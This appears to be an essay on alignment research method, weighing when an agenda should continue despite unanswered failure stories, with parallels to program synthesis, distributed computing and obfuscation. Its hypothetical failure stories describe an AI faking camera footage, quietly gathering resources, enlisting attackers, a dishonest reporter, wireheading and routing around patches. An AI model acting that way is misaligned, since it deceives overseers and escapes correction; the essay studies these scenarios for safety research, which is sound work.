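# When an Alignment Research Agenda Should Continue Despite an Unanswered Counterexample

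## Research by proposal and counterexample

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of the theoretical work proceeds by proposal and counterexample. One researcher proposes a way to train an AI, and then the same researcher or another looks for a situation in which that training would produce an AI that works against its users. Sometimes they find a failure that nobody knows how to fix, and the proposal's supporters have to decide whether to drop the idea or keep working on it without a solution to that failure. Computer scientists have often faced the same decision, and dropping the idea has not always been the right choice.

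In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) imagines a simple case in which an AI sees through cameras and acts through motors. Its designers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Once in use, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the best rating.

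Suppose the predictive model becomes more accurate than the raters' own understanding of the world. Some plans then gain influence in ways that the model can predict but no human viewer would notice. With enough influence, the AI can take over the cameras and make them show fake footage, which can look better than any future the AI could really bring about. Since the search picks the plan whose video scores highest, it settles on one that quietly gathers resources and fakes the footage, even though nobody asked for deception.

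Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but he doesn't claim to know whether or when it will. He still concludes that human ratings alone are not a solution, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world. Such an account is a failure story, an informal counterexample that plausibly describes how a proposed method leads to disaster. It becomes a standing counterexample when the method's defenders accept it or cannot rebut it, and have not yet fixed the problem.

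### The method step by step

Christiano wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rules out an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces such an AI. He also rules it out if it is so costly or weak that developers would prefer the unsafe alternative. Without this second condition, a researcher could answer most failure stories by having the AI do less.

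Christiano starts from a rough proposal. If he cannot yet see how it fails, he first tries to tell a story that would defeat the whole class of similar algorithms. When that does not work, he fills in details of the algorithm, since a concrete algorithm is easier to attack than a vague one. He also fills in details of the story to find out whether it is coherent. In the camera case, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

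Imitative generalization, one of Christiano's later proposals, looks for a model that a human can understand and use to predict the video, rather than accepting any model that predicts it. In the failure story, the AI has learned to simulate the world atom by atom and reads the video data directly off the simulated atoms. A human needs all those low-level facts to match its predictions. Any further statement about how atoms relate to people or cameras makes the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search favors models that leave out the statements the human cares about. Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But he could remove the contradiction by retelling the story with a model that was merely simpler or stranger than human concepts, and the original difficulty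 remained.

Once a failure story has survived this treatment, the researcher can repair the algorithm or design a new one around the known failures. If no new algorithm comes to mind, the researcher can examine the stories more closely and perhaps adopt an explicit assumption about the world that excludes them. The last resort is to combine the separate stories into a general account of why the task may be impossible, which Christiano counts as a second kind of victory. If a precise algorithm survives every attempt to break it, the next step is to build it and test it in practice. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

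Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the procedure into a game between two roles, and the name builder-breaker comes from there. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what the AI has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there. One round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on situations that humans fully understand, and hope that it stays honest in situations they do not.
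2. The breaker proposes a test case, specifying how the AI and the humans each reason about the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This one translates the AI's own conclusions into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
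5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, and can ask for more detail in order to find an inconsistency.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another counterexample. Otherwise the builder needs another strategy.

The next exchange in their game illustrates a patch, a change that blocks one known counterexample without removing its cause. The builder has a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an onlooker, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the onlooker now gets some training answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It catches every trick a human operator could devise but misses an attack based on physics that no human knows. The patch fails because the labels still depend on human understanding, which was the original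 problem. After similar exchanges over AI research assistants and imitative generalization, Christiano and colleagues concluded that better training data would not be enough, and turned to ways of making training favour the honest reporter even where both reporters fit the data equally well.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, prefers to see the game as cooperative. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes both players as mapping the same space of proposals, with the builder guarding against rejecting good ones and the breaker against accepting bad ones. In the early rounds, the builder usually has only a constructive sketch, an outline of a solution's main steps with some missing or unproved. Demski takes it as a good sign when the breaker can raise only fiddly technical objections to a sketch, because if the whole plan looked doomed, the breaker should have raised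 a more basic objection.

### Worst cases and black boxes

Both versions of the research method require a worst-case guarantee, which means that an alignment method must work in every case the stated assumptions allow. Theorists use the same standard for ordinary algorithms. A route-finding program that is fast on most maps but extremely slow on one has no worst-case guarantee of speed, even if that map rarely turns up. In alignment, the cases are ways the world might be or ways an AI might think, and researchers disagree about how plausible a case has to be before it counts.

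Christiano and colleagues set the bar this high for two reasons. They fear that a strategy that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also expect the high bar to speed up research, because researchers can test an idea against a toy example in an afternoon instead of waiting for experiments. Demski points out that a builder can play the same game without assuming the worst case, by claiming only that a method will probably work, provided the argument states its probabilities.

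Black-box access to a program or a judge means being able to get its answers without seeing how it produces them. The two reporters in the vault example give identical answers to every training question, so a trainer with only black-box access has no ground for preferring the honest one. More questions would help only if they came from situations where the reporters differ, but no human can supply the right answer in those situations. To tell the reporters apart, the trainer needs some information about how they work inside.

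### The same two quantifiers in programming

What the builder wants to establish has a definite logical form: there is a method such that, in every plausible world, the method is safe. In symbols,

∃m ∀w Safe(m, w).

Reversing the quantifiers gives "for every world there is a safe method", which is a much weaker statement and of little use to developers who do not know which world they are in. The breaker tries to refute one candidate m at a time by finding a single world w in which it is unsafe.

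Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, has the same structure. Lecturers at the University of Washington state its central problem as finding a program that meets its specification on every input. Nobody can try all programs on all inputs. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a way around this called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A programmer writes a program with holes. One procedure fills the holes so that the program works on a short list of test inputs. A second procedure looks for any input on which the resulting program fails and adds it to the list. The two alternate until the second finds no failing input. Each procedure handles only one quantifier, because the first looks for a program that works on a short list and the second looks for one bad input for a single program.

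In Solar-Lezama's smallest example, the synthesizer has to find a constant c such that x × c always equals x + x. If the first test input is 0, every constant passes, and the synthesizer might pick 7. The checker then finds that input 1 gives 7 where it should give 2. With both 0 and 1 as test inputs, only c = 2 passes, and the checker accepts it.

Program synthesis by proposal and counterexample takes far fewer rounds than one might expect. Given a sketch, or partial program, of the AES encryption cipher, the system filled in more than 1,024 missing constants after examining 600 candidates. Across 30 test problems, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible programs, at about one extra round for every fifteen doublings. A single well-chosen input could rule out a huge number of wrong programs. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier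 Properties* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) uses the same effect by turning counterexamples into general constraints on the form of candidates.

The cases where it works badly are more instructive for alignment. One of Solar-Lezama's test problems was a lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers, with every entry blank. Each counterexample gave the synthesizer only one entry, so it needed as many rounds as there were inputs. Another sketch called for a whole number whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 without end. No such number exists, because every whole number has finitely many digits. If nothing limits the size of the candidates, the loop runs forever, replacing each failed number with a longer one that fails a little further along. An observer would see every counterexample answered, even though the search had no solution from the start. A long record of answered counterexamples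 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and how much each one eliminates matters more.

Alignment researchers also lack two guarantees that the programmers have. When the number of candidates is limited, the synthesizer can rule them all out, which proves that the sketch has no solution. The checker searches all inputs up to a fixed size, so if it finds no counterexample, none exists up to that size. But a human breaker may be unable to think of a failure story even when one exists.

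### Working on both sides at once

The computer scientist Nancy Lynch gave advice on this kind of search long before anyone applied it to alignment. She studies distributed computing, in which many processes have to coordinate although each has access to only part of the system. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) reports that her intuitions about whether a task was possible had been wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues therefore alternated between trying to construct an algorithm and trying to prove that none could exist, switching whenever they got stuck.

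Her best illustration concerns how many values a shared variable must be able to hold when n processes communicate through it to take turns using a resource. Lynch and her colleagues first required bounded waiting, a limit on how often others may overtake a waiting process, and proved that the variable needs at least n + 1 values. In the proof, processes arrive one by one and each halts while waiting. With too few values, the variable must at some point hold the same value as it did before some process arrived. The earlier processes then run as they would without the newcomer, and can overtake it any number of times.

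They then relaxed the requirement so that others could overtake a process any number of times, provided it eventually got its turn. It still seemed very unlikely that n processes could share fairly without enough values for each to record its presence, so the group tried to prove that about n values were necessary. Every attempt failed, but by studying why, they worked out what features a successful algorithm would need and found one that used only about n/2 values. Lynch notes that a failed algorithm can also lead to an impossibility proof, when the reason it fails turns out to apply to every algorithm.

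### What a counterexample rules out

The scope of a counterexample is what it rules out. Four scopes recur in both fields:

- One version of a method: the story about simulated atoms defeats what Christiano calls the "naive version" of imitative generalization, and leaves room for refinements.
- A family of methods: if an AI's model of the world came from a search too large to split into pieces that an assistant could check, then every scheme that relies on such splitting fails, including the one in which two AIs debate before a human judge.
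- A proof technique: Lynch's argument for n + 1 values breaks down under the relaxed rule, because the halted process must eventually take a step and may give itself away, yet other arguments still prove a smaller lower bound.
- The goal itself: no procedure can guarantee agreement among three processes if one of them may send false and inconsistent messages.

A counterexample's scope depends on how much it relies on details of the particular method it attacks. Teaching notes from MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* give an extreme example of a narrow one. A checker refutes a faulty program with a counterexample that records the program's intermediate values as well as its input. Swapping two additions doesn't change what the program computes, but the counterexample no longer applies, so the equally faulty new program has to be refuted separately.

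The proof about three processes, by contrast, covers every procedure anyone could write, because it doesn't depend on how the processes work inside. It uses a ring made of two copies of each process, in the order p, q, r, p, q, r. The first three start with the value 0 and the rest with 1. Any two neighbours receive exactly the messages they would receive in a group of three whose third member was lying, so they have to behave correctly. The first p and q both started with 0, so they must settle on 0. The last q and r must likewise settle on 1. But the last r and the first p are also neighbours and must agree, which is a contradiction.

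Even a result that broad holds only under its assumptions. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published the best-known impossibility theorem in distributed computing. It shows that processes cannot be sure of reaching agreement if even one may fail and there is no limit on how long a message can take. As The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) recounts, researchers already knew how to solve the problem for processes that run in step.

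In alignment, the scope of a counterexample is often unknown when it appears, and an unanswered one can seem to rule out the goal when it rules out only the proposals so far. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the diamond example, offered prizes for outside proposals even though it had no strategy without a counterexample. It wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the AI would give plainly wrong answers despite knowing better.

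Pursuing an idea means continuing to research it, while relying on it means using it where its failure would do harm. Christiano was happy to spend his research time on a search that he thought had at best even odds of success, but he wrote that he would want a lot more work done before deploying any algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic.

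## How much weight a failure story should carry

A failure story is a claim that a method cannot rule out a particular failure, but readers often mistake it for a forecast. Demski gives an example in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Newcomers to alignment sometimes conclude that researchers are confident an AI trained by reward will "wirehead", meaning seize control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. The objection is that reward alone cannot rule this out, because an AI that cares about the task and one that cares about the reward signal can earn the same reward in training. A plan that assumed the AI would wirehead would therefore have about as serious a problem as one that assumed it would not.

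A researcher can accept a failure story and still think the failure unlikely. Alignment researchers often agree on the stories but disagree about how much a story should count against further work.

### Plausible until shown implausible

In the comments under *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he treats a failure story as basically plausible until someone proves otherwise. Even with this strict rule, he put his chance of success at 25–50%.

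Christiano's main reason was that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as he sees it, surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Theorists failed for decades to settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but even there they found explanations of why it is so hard. Christiano thinks worst-case alignment resembles these theory problems more than the messy practical problem does. He also knew of no good reason why it should be impossible, and over ten years of work he had gone from near hopelessness to a series of partial solutions.

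The argument from theory problems suggests that worst-case alignment will probably be resolved one way or the other, but it gives little evidence about which way. The track record also comes from a field whose members tend to pick tractable problems, as Christiano notes in the same post. He cites the imprecision of the alignment problem as a big reason for extra doubt.

Christiano's optimism therefore rests heavily on his intuition that designers who know what they are doing should be able to avoid egregious misalignment. He compared such misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes. Carelessly written software allows this by default, but careful programmers should be able to prevent it however compression works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about alignment,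 disagreed. When another commenter pointed out that real bridges stand up even though most possible designs would collapse, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can yet sketch an alignment "bridge" that would stand. Christiano called his grounds a soup of optimistic intuitions. Those intuitions seem enough to justify a researcher's time, but they are not evidence that any particular failure story has an answer.

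### When every patch invites another

Yudkowsky's best general argument against repairing proposals one failure at a time appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it starts planning research into an unlisted one. As they add more penalties, it builds a machine to administer the drug, then pays humans to do so, then plans an advertising campaign. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will and notices it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

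An AI maximizes some function U₁ and finds an option X₁ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P₁, giving U₂ = U₁ + P₁. When the AI's range of options next expands, the best option under U₂ is often one similar to X₁ that falls just outside the penalty.

This happens only when the AI is searching for whatever best meets its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of a bad option, and the programmers cannot state exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, someone who forbids the center square can check that no other square plays the same role. The pattern has been reported in a real program. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* includes a reader's account of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that played a naval wargame and several times found a strategy close to the one that a rule change had blocked.

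Christiano replied that the argument refutes a type of design, an AI that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties. That design looked totally doomed to him, so he expected sensible researchers to build something else, such as an AI that takes the actions its overseers would approve of. Yudkowsky suspected that this alternative would contain the same kind of search once somebody filled in the details. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises another possible reply, that an AI could learn the general rule behind the patches from enough examples, but asks whether the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

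In 2022, Nate Soares, from the same institute as Yudkowsky, applied a related test to about a dozen research plans. He asked whether each plan, if it achieved everything its author hoped, would help with what he calls the sharp left turn. This is a point he expects AI systems to reach, when their abilities suddenly extend far beyond their training but their good behavior does not. He compares it to natural selection, which shaped humans to leave descendants but did not stop them from inventing birth control.

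Soares thinks that the honest reporter in the diamond vault would not keep up with the AI. The AI might gain its new abilities outside the training that the reporter follows, in the way that humans get much of their ability from books and culture rather than genes. It might also start to think in concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself have become dangerously capable, and someone would have to keep it honest through the same change. Soares is more favorable toward John Wentworth's search for concepts that any capable mind would form. He doubts that it will succeed, but thinks success would solve a large part of the problem he cares about. He judges each plan more by what it aims at than by its chance of success.

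Christiano answered that the sharp left turn was too vague to design against. He preferred to write down specific ways an AI's abilities could outrun its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or trial and error after deployment, and to ask whether a safety method would keep pace. Some of these cases posed real problems, but none looked fatal to him. Wentworth objected that making a vague worry concrete might be the hardest part of the work, in which case researchers who wait for concrete cases will never get to it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant examples of how the difficulty defeats particular proposals, and that these didn't have to be formal.

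Christiano seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange about which research to pursue, because a worry without examples gives researchers nothing to fix. The vague worry deserves more weight when developers decide whether to rely on a method. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal, which would leave developers no chance to observe an unforeseen failure and patch it.

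### Probabilities and experiments

When a builder claims only probable safety, as Demski allows, the weight of a counterexample depends on how likely it is. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins this happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be far too often if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins the builder can ignore that possibility. One improbable story may also suggest many others like it, and then the builder has to consider the chance that at least one of them will come true.

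Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before the case for safety fails. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair, the margin is one, because losing any single assumption still leaves one argument intact. He warns that people can inflate the margin by accepting weak arguments.

Coins have known probabilities, whereas nobody knows the chance that a future AI will think in a particular way. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi draws on a technique from theoretical computer science that avoids this difficulty. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to find the best plan under linear constraints, is extremely slow on some inputs but fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy by adding a little random noise to each input and averaging the running time over the noise. They then looked for the input with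 the worst average:

max over x of E[T(x + g)],

where T is the running time and g is the noise. The slow inputs turned out to be so isolated that a slight disturbance makes them easy.

Shimi uses this to explain the argument that most goals give a capable AI reason to protect itself and gather resources. In that argument, harmless goals are isolated, so a designer who aims at one and misses slightly will probably hit a dangerous one. The same check is useful for any failure story. A story that depends on exact details deserves less weight than one that still holds when its details change, as Christiano's story about simulated atoms did.

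Alex Turner, who also works on alignment, argued in the comments under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game pushes researchers into a small, contorted part of the solution space. He imagines a network that first learns by imitation and then receives a reward for approaching diamonds. He conjectures that the network at that stage has a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, so the reward will strengthen its tendency to seek diamonds. The breaker replies that the network might learn to pursue the reward instead. Turner accepts that this could happen, but thinks researchers too often conclude that ordinary reward training is ruled out, when they could ask which training conditions produce the failure. He suggested looking inside such a network for the concepts that drive its decisions and tracking which of them the reward builds on.

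Demski answered that running this test would be a perfectly good move for the builder. He was less sure that the result would carry over to much more capable systems, since a large enough network might already contain small parts that model the training process. Turner replied that this argument would count against every training signal, even a perfect one. He also conceded that he was objecting to how he had seen people play the game, not to its ideal form.

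Turner has another reason to think that demanding worst-case robustness misstates the problem. In many proposals, one component searches for plans that a second component, the grader, will score highly. The searcher is in effect looking for the grader's mistakes, so the grader has to be right about every possible plan. Turner compares two children. One wants to work hard, while the other wants whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and as he gets cleverer he finds ways to earn the rating without the work. The first child's mother doesn't need to be impossible to fool. Turner concludes that the impossible standard comes from the design, not the task. But someone still has to show that training produces a system like the first child, and the two children behave much the same while they are young.

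Others put most of their hope in experiments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes aligning superhuman systems as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models advance. Christiano accepts much of this. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. An experiment on current models can refute a failure story's account of how training works, but it is weaker evidence about systems with abilities that no current model has. Soares complained that critics expected his theory to predict early warnings, which it does not.

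### Iterated amplification as a test case

Christiano's own proposal of iterated amplification shows how these standards work in practice. A person H receives a hard question, splits it into easier ones, and hands them to many copies of an AI assistant A₀. Training then produces a faster model A₁ that imitates the whole group, and copies of A₁ help the person in the next round. In general,

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

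Amplify stands for the person working with many assistants, and Distill stands for training a single faster model. The hope is that each round produces a more capable assistant that is as trustworthy as the previous one.

Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that a system built from trustworthy parts may not be trustworthy. If each worker lives for one day and sees one small piece of the task, the group might design something that no worker understands, and the workers' good intentions would not influence it. He also doubted that such workers could produce advanced mathematics without blindly carrying out the steps of some other AI.

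More broadly, he objected that he could find no consistent way to fill in the details. Exact imitation of a good person would preserve that person's good intentions. But only an extremely powerful AI could imitate someone exactly, and nobody would yet have reason to trust it. A looser imitation would be easier to learn, but might contain harmful features that a human inspector would miss. Each answer Christiano gave seemed to make another difficulty worse.

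Christiano agreed that these were legitimate difficulties, but said he wasn't relying on exact imitation or on good parts always making a good whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. A more capable overseer with some view of the weaker agent's thinking would check each step. He proposed to "actually run the experiment" to test whether small contributions can add up to advanced work, once the two of them had found simple tasks on which they expected different results.

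Failure stories did change parts of the plan. One idea had been to train about a million predictors and use their disagreements to catch dishonest ones. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system need a million times as much compute. Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, and that he had already become pessimistic about the variants that needed less compute. He also said he would be largely convinced that the whole approach was doomed if someone made a persuasive case that either the overseer's check or reliable behavior in the worst case was impossible. He needed little proof to reject a version of the plan, but much more to give up the agenda.

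Yudkowsky did the same as a critic of the scheme. He thought it could not work as it stood, but still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a harder question under *My research methodology* by asking what had made Christiano's later account of the problem convincing enough to change direction. Shah thought the account was largely a clearer and more general form of an objection people had raised by about 2016. The objection was that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one, because dividing the question doesn't help when nobody knows the other language. A neural network can learn the other language from a large amount of text, but the group may then have no way to check what the network does in that language.

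Christiano replied that he had almost always been able to tell some story of how amplification could fail. In 2016, however, he thought the group of assistants might itself do the learning, with different assistants studying different parts of the text. But a trained model could not memorize all the intermediate results, such as summaries of each half of the data, and recomputing them for every question would take too much compute. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided it needed more fundamental additions. His colleague Geoffrey Irving worried less, partly because Irving wanted a method that was good enough in practice.

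The delay also had causes unrelated to the argument. Christiano moved to applied work in 2016, and he said that much of his later writing set out conclusions he had already reached. That shortens the real delay to roughly two years, although outsiders could hardly have known this at the time.

His answer justifies continuing in 2016, since the objection had a specific possible repair that nobody had yet ruled out. It is less reassuring about how promptly he checked that repair. He admitted that a related problem with very large groups should have been obvious in advance, but said there were too many possibly broken parts to give each one proper attention. He was also recalling these events from memory, and his own judgment was in question. If the account is accurate, he changed direction when he understood why the repair failed, and "plausible until proven implausible" did not determine the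 timing.

### Stories, barriers and theorems

Shimi compares some alignment arguments with the barriers around P versus NP. Complexity theorists proved that three kinds of proof technique cannot settle that question by themselves. One barrier covers every proof that would still work if all computers could get instant answers to the same extra problem, whichever problem that was. Theorists found one such problem that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no proof of this kind can settle the question. The barriers leave P versus NP open, but they let theorists quickly reject many attempted proofs.

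Shimi thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis serves the same purpose in alignment. It holds that an AI's competence places little restriction on its goals. Anyone who argues that a competent AI will naturally want what people want therefore needs a reason other than its competence. Bostrom allows that some goals may require a minimum of ability, but this doesn't show that a competent AI will share people's goals. A good failure story can be useful in the same way. After the translation case, anyone proposing a new form of amplification had to explain how the group would learn things that none of its members knew.

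But the comparison makes informal stories look stronger than they are. A barrier is a theorem about an exactly defined set of proofs, while the set of methods that a failure story defeats is usually only loosely defined. Christiano concedes that nobody can specify every relevant fact in a story about the world, whereas a theorist can specify every point and connection of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. He thinks this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he considers the difference one of degree, since he can sometimes describe the AI in a story exactly, down to the order in which it searches for proofs.

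Shah pointed to a more serious weakness, which is that someone can always say a model learned a rule that works in every situation its designers considered but fails in one they overlooked. This story is plausible for any method, so it cannot help anyone choose between methods. Christiano's answer is to keep asking for details, such as what the rule is and why its failure would lead the AI to kill people. He stops after a limited number of attempts if the story still holds together. Shah accepted that Christiano does this, but doubted his own ability to do it. Mathematicians can check a proof without sharing its author's intuitions, whereas two careful researchers may disagree about whether a failure story is detailed enough to count.

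One advantage of informal stories over theorems is that they can challenge the assumptions. Christiano expected that for almost any practical system with a security proof, someone with theoretical training could quickly describe attacks the proof does not cover.

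## Weakening the goal: program obfuscation

Cryptographers wanted a program obfuscator, a compiler that turns any program into one that does the same job but that nobody can understand. In 2001 seven researchers proved that the most natural form of this goal is impossible, which is a stronger counterexample than any failure story. Their paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which they did not know how to reach. In 2020 three cryptographers, one of whom had co-written the 2001 paper, showed how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, although nobody had answered the original counterexample.

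### The virtual black box

In the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave obfuscation as a reason to think it was possible. The owner of a secret key for an ordinary cipher could scramble the encryption program so thoroughly that nobody could find the key in it, and publish the result. Everyone could then encrypt messages, but only the owner could decrypt them. An obfuscator would also let a company sell software without revealing a secret algorithm inside it. A server could compute on encrypted data by running a scrambled program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result.

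Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of the 2001 paper, set three conditions for an obfuscator O. The scrambled program O(P) must compute the same function as P. It may be longer and slower, but only polynomially so. It must also be a virtual black box, which means that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute from O(P), someone who only runs P on chosen inputs could compute too. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

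|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|).

Here Sᴾ means that S has only black-box access to P, and ε is an error that becomes negligible as programs get longer. The attacker outputs a single bit, such as a guess about one property of the program. If attackers could output whole strings, the goal would be impossible to meet, because an attacker could print the scrambled program, which a black-box user generally could not write. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version of the goal because that made their impossibility result stronger.

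The goal did not look absurd, since programmers know how hard it is to read other people's code. Theorems such as the undecidability of the halting problem also suggest that running a program may be the only useful thing to do with it.

### A program that runs on its own code

The counterexample starts with two programs. Choose two random strings α and β, each k bits long, and define

C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of zeros otherwise;

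D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

D takes the code of another program as its input, runs that program on α, and checks whether β comes out.

Someone with only black-box access to C and D has almost no chance of telling C from a program that always outputs zeros. A guess at α is right with probability 1 in 2ᵏ. D outputs 1 only when it receives a program that turns α into β, and writing one without knowing those strings would take extraordinary luck. But someone who has code for both, however scrambled, can feed the code of C to D and get a 1, without understanding either program. With the all-zeros program in place of C, the output would almost certainly be 0. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because D only runs its input program and scrambling leaves that program's behaviour unchanged.

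Barak and colleagues then merged the two into one program F, whose first input bit selects which part to run: F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). An attacker with any scrambled version of F can set the first bit to 0 to get a program for C and to 1 to get a program for D, then run D on C, which in effect runs F on its own code. The attacker thus learns a fact about F that someone who can run F but not see any code for it cannot learn.

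One technical problem remained because cryptographers often model programs as circuits, which accept inputs of a fixed length, and a scrambled C might be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues therefore had D supply an encrypted copy of α. The attacker works through C one logic gate at a time, using D to perform each operation on the encrypted bits. D then tests whether the final result is an encryption of β and, if so, outputs α. Another part of the program outputs the remaining secrets to anyone who enters α, so the attacker can reconstruct the whole source code from any program that behaves the same way. The encryption requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An efficient obfuscator would itself provide one, so the proof needs no unproved assumption.

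The result also holds for most weaker versions of the goal. It holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, has to hide only one bit, or may produce a program that occasionally gives a wrong answer. Under standard assumptions, it also holds for very shallow circuits. Barak and colleagues constructed encryption schemes that meet the usual definitions of security, yet whose keys anyone can extract from any program that encrypts with them, so Diffie and Hellman's suggestion fails as a general method.

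Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it doesn't look like a program anyone would want to protect. They still concluded that the virtual black box was the wrong aim for a general-purpose obfuscator, because the proof relies on a difference between having a program and having only black-box access to it that no obfuscator can remove. A program is a short description of a function, and anyone who has it can run other programs on that description. They left open whether programs could be made unintelligible in some other precise sense, and proposed two weaker definitions for others to investigate.

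### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The weaker of their two definitions compares programs that do the same thing. An obfuscator O satisfies it if, for any two programs C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function, no efficient attacker A can tell the scrambled forms apart:

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(k).

The 2001 counterexample does not apply to this definition. Every program that behaves like F reveals the same secret, so the secret does not help anyone tell two such programs apart. iO hides only which of the programs with the same behaviour the programmer chose.

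*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) illustrates this with a polynomial. The expression (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ and its eight-term expansion are two ways to compute the same thing. Someone who wanted to hide which one they started from could publish the expansion. But for a polynomial in many variables, this standard form can be exponentially longer than the original, and is often too long to write down. An iO scheme instead produces a program that is as good as a standard form to any efficient observer.

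Barak and colleagues saw only "(very slight)" hope of achieving this. Their only evidence was that iO is easy with unlimited time. The obfuscator lists all programs of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function, so it always turns equivalent programs of the same size into the same program. Jain and colleagues add that a fast algorithm for all problems in NP would let the obfuscator find that program efficiently, and iO would then exist. An unconditional proof that iO is impossible would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. That made such a proof unlikely, although someone could still have found one that assumed one-way functions exist.

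They also doubted that iO would be useful, since it guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions. Suppose a banking program has a password written into its code. iO will hide the password if some equally long program does the same job without revealing it. But a programmer who has that other program seems to have no need for iO.

Barak and colleagues proved that iO is about as good as any other obfuscator. Suppose another obfuscator O′ can hide some secret in C. Pad C with useless instructions until it is as long as O′(C). The padded C and O′(C) have the same length and the same behaviour, so their iO-scrambled forms look alike. The scrambled form of O′(C) cannot reveal more than O′(C) does, because anyone who has O′(C) can compute it. So scrambling the padded C with iO hides the secret too. This argument does not establish which secrets the best possible obfuscator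 can hide, and that question stayed open for more than a decade.

### The first candidate and its multilinear maps

In 2013, Sanjam Garg, Amit Sahai and four co-authors published the first candidate for iO. They write a program as a long sequence of small matrices. Each input determines which matrices to multiply, and the product gives the program's output. Random factors garble every matrix and cancel out only if the user combines the matrices correctly. This method works directly for circuits of low depth. They encrypt larger programs with a scheme that allows computation on encrypted data, and obfuscate only the step that decrypts the result.

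The construction relied on multilinear maps to hide the numbers in the matrices while still letting people calculate with them. The simplest version of the idea hides a number a as gᵃ, in a mathematical group where recovering a from gᵃ is hard. Multiplying two hidden numbers' encodings adds the numbers, since gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ. A bilinear map, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves, also allows one multiplication:

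e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = hᵃᵇ.

A multilinear map of degree d would allow products of up to d hidden numbers. A user could then evaluate any polynomial of degree d on the hidden numbers and test whether the answer is zero, and ideally would learn nothing else.

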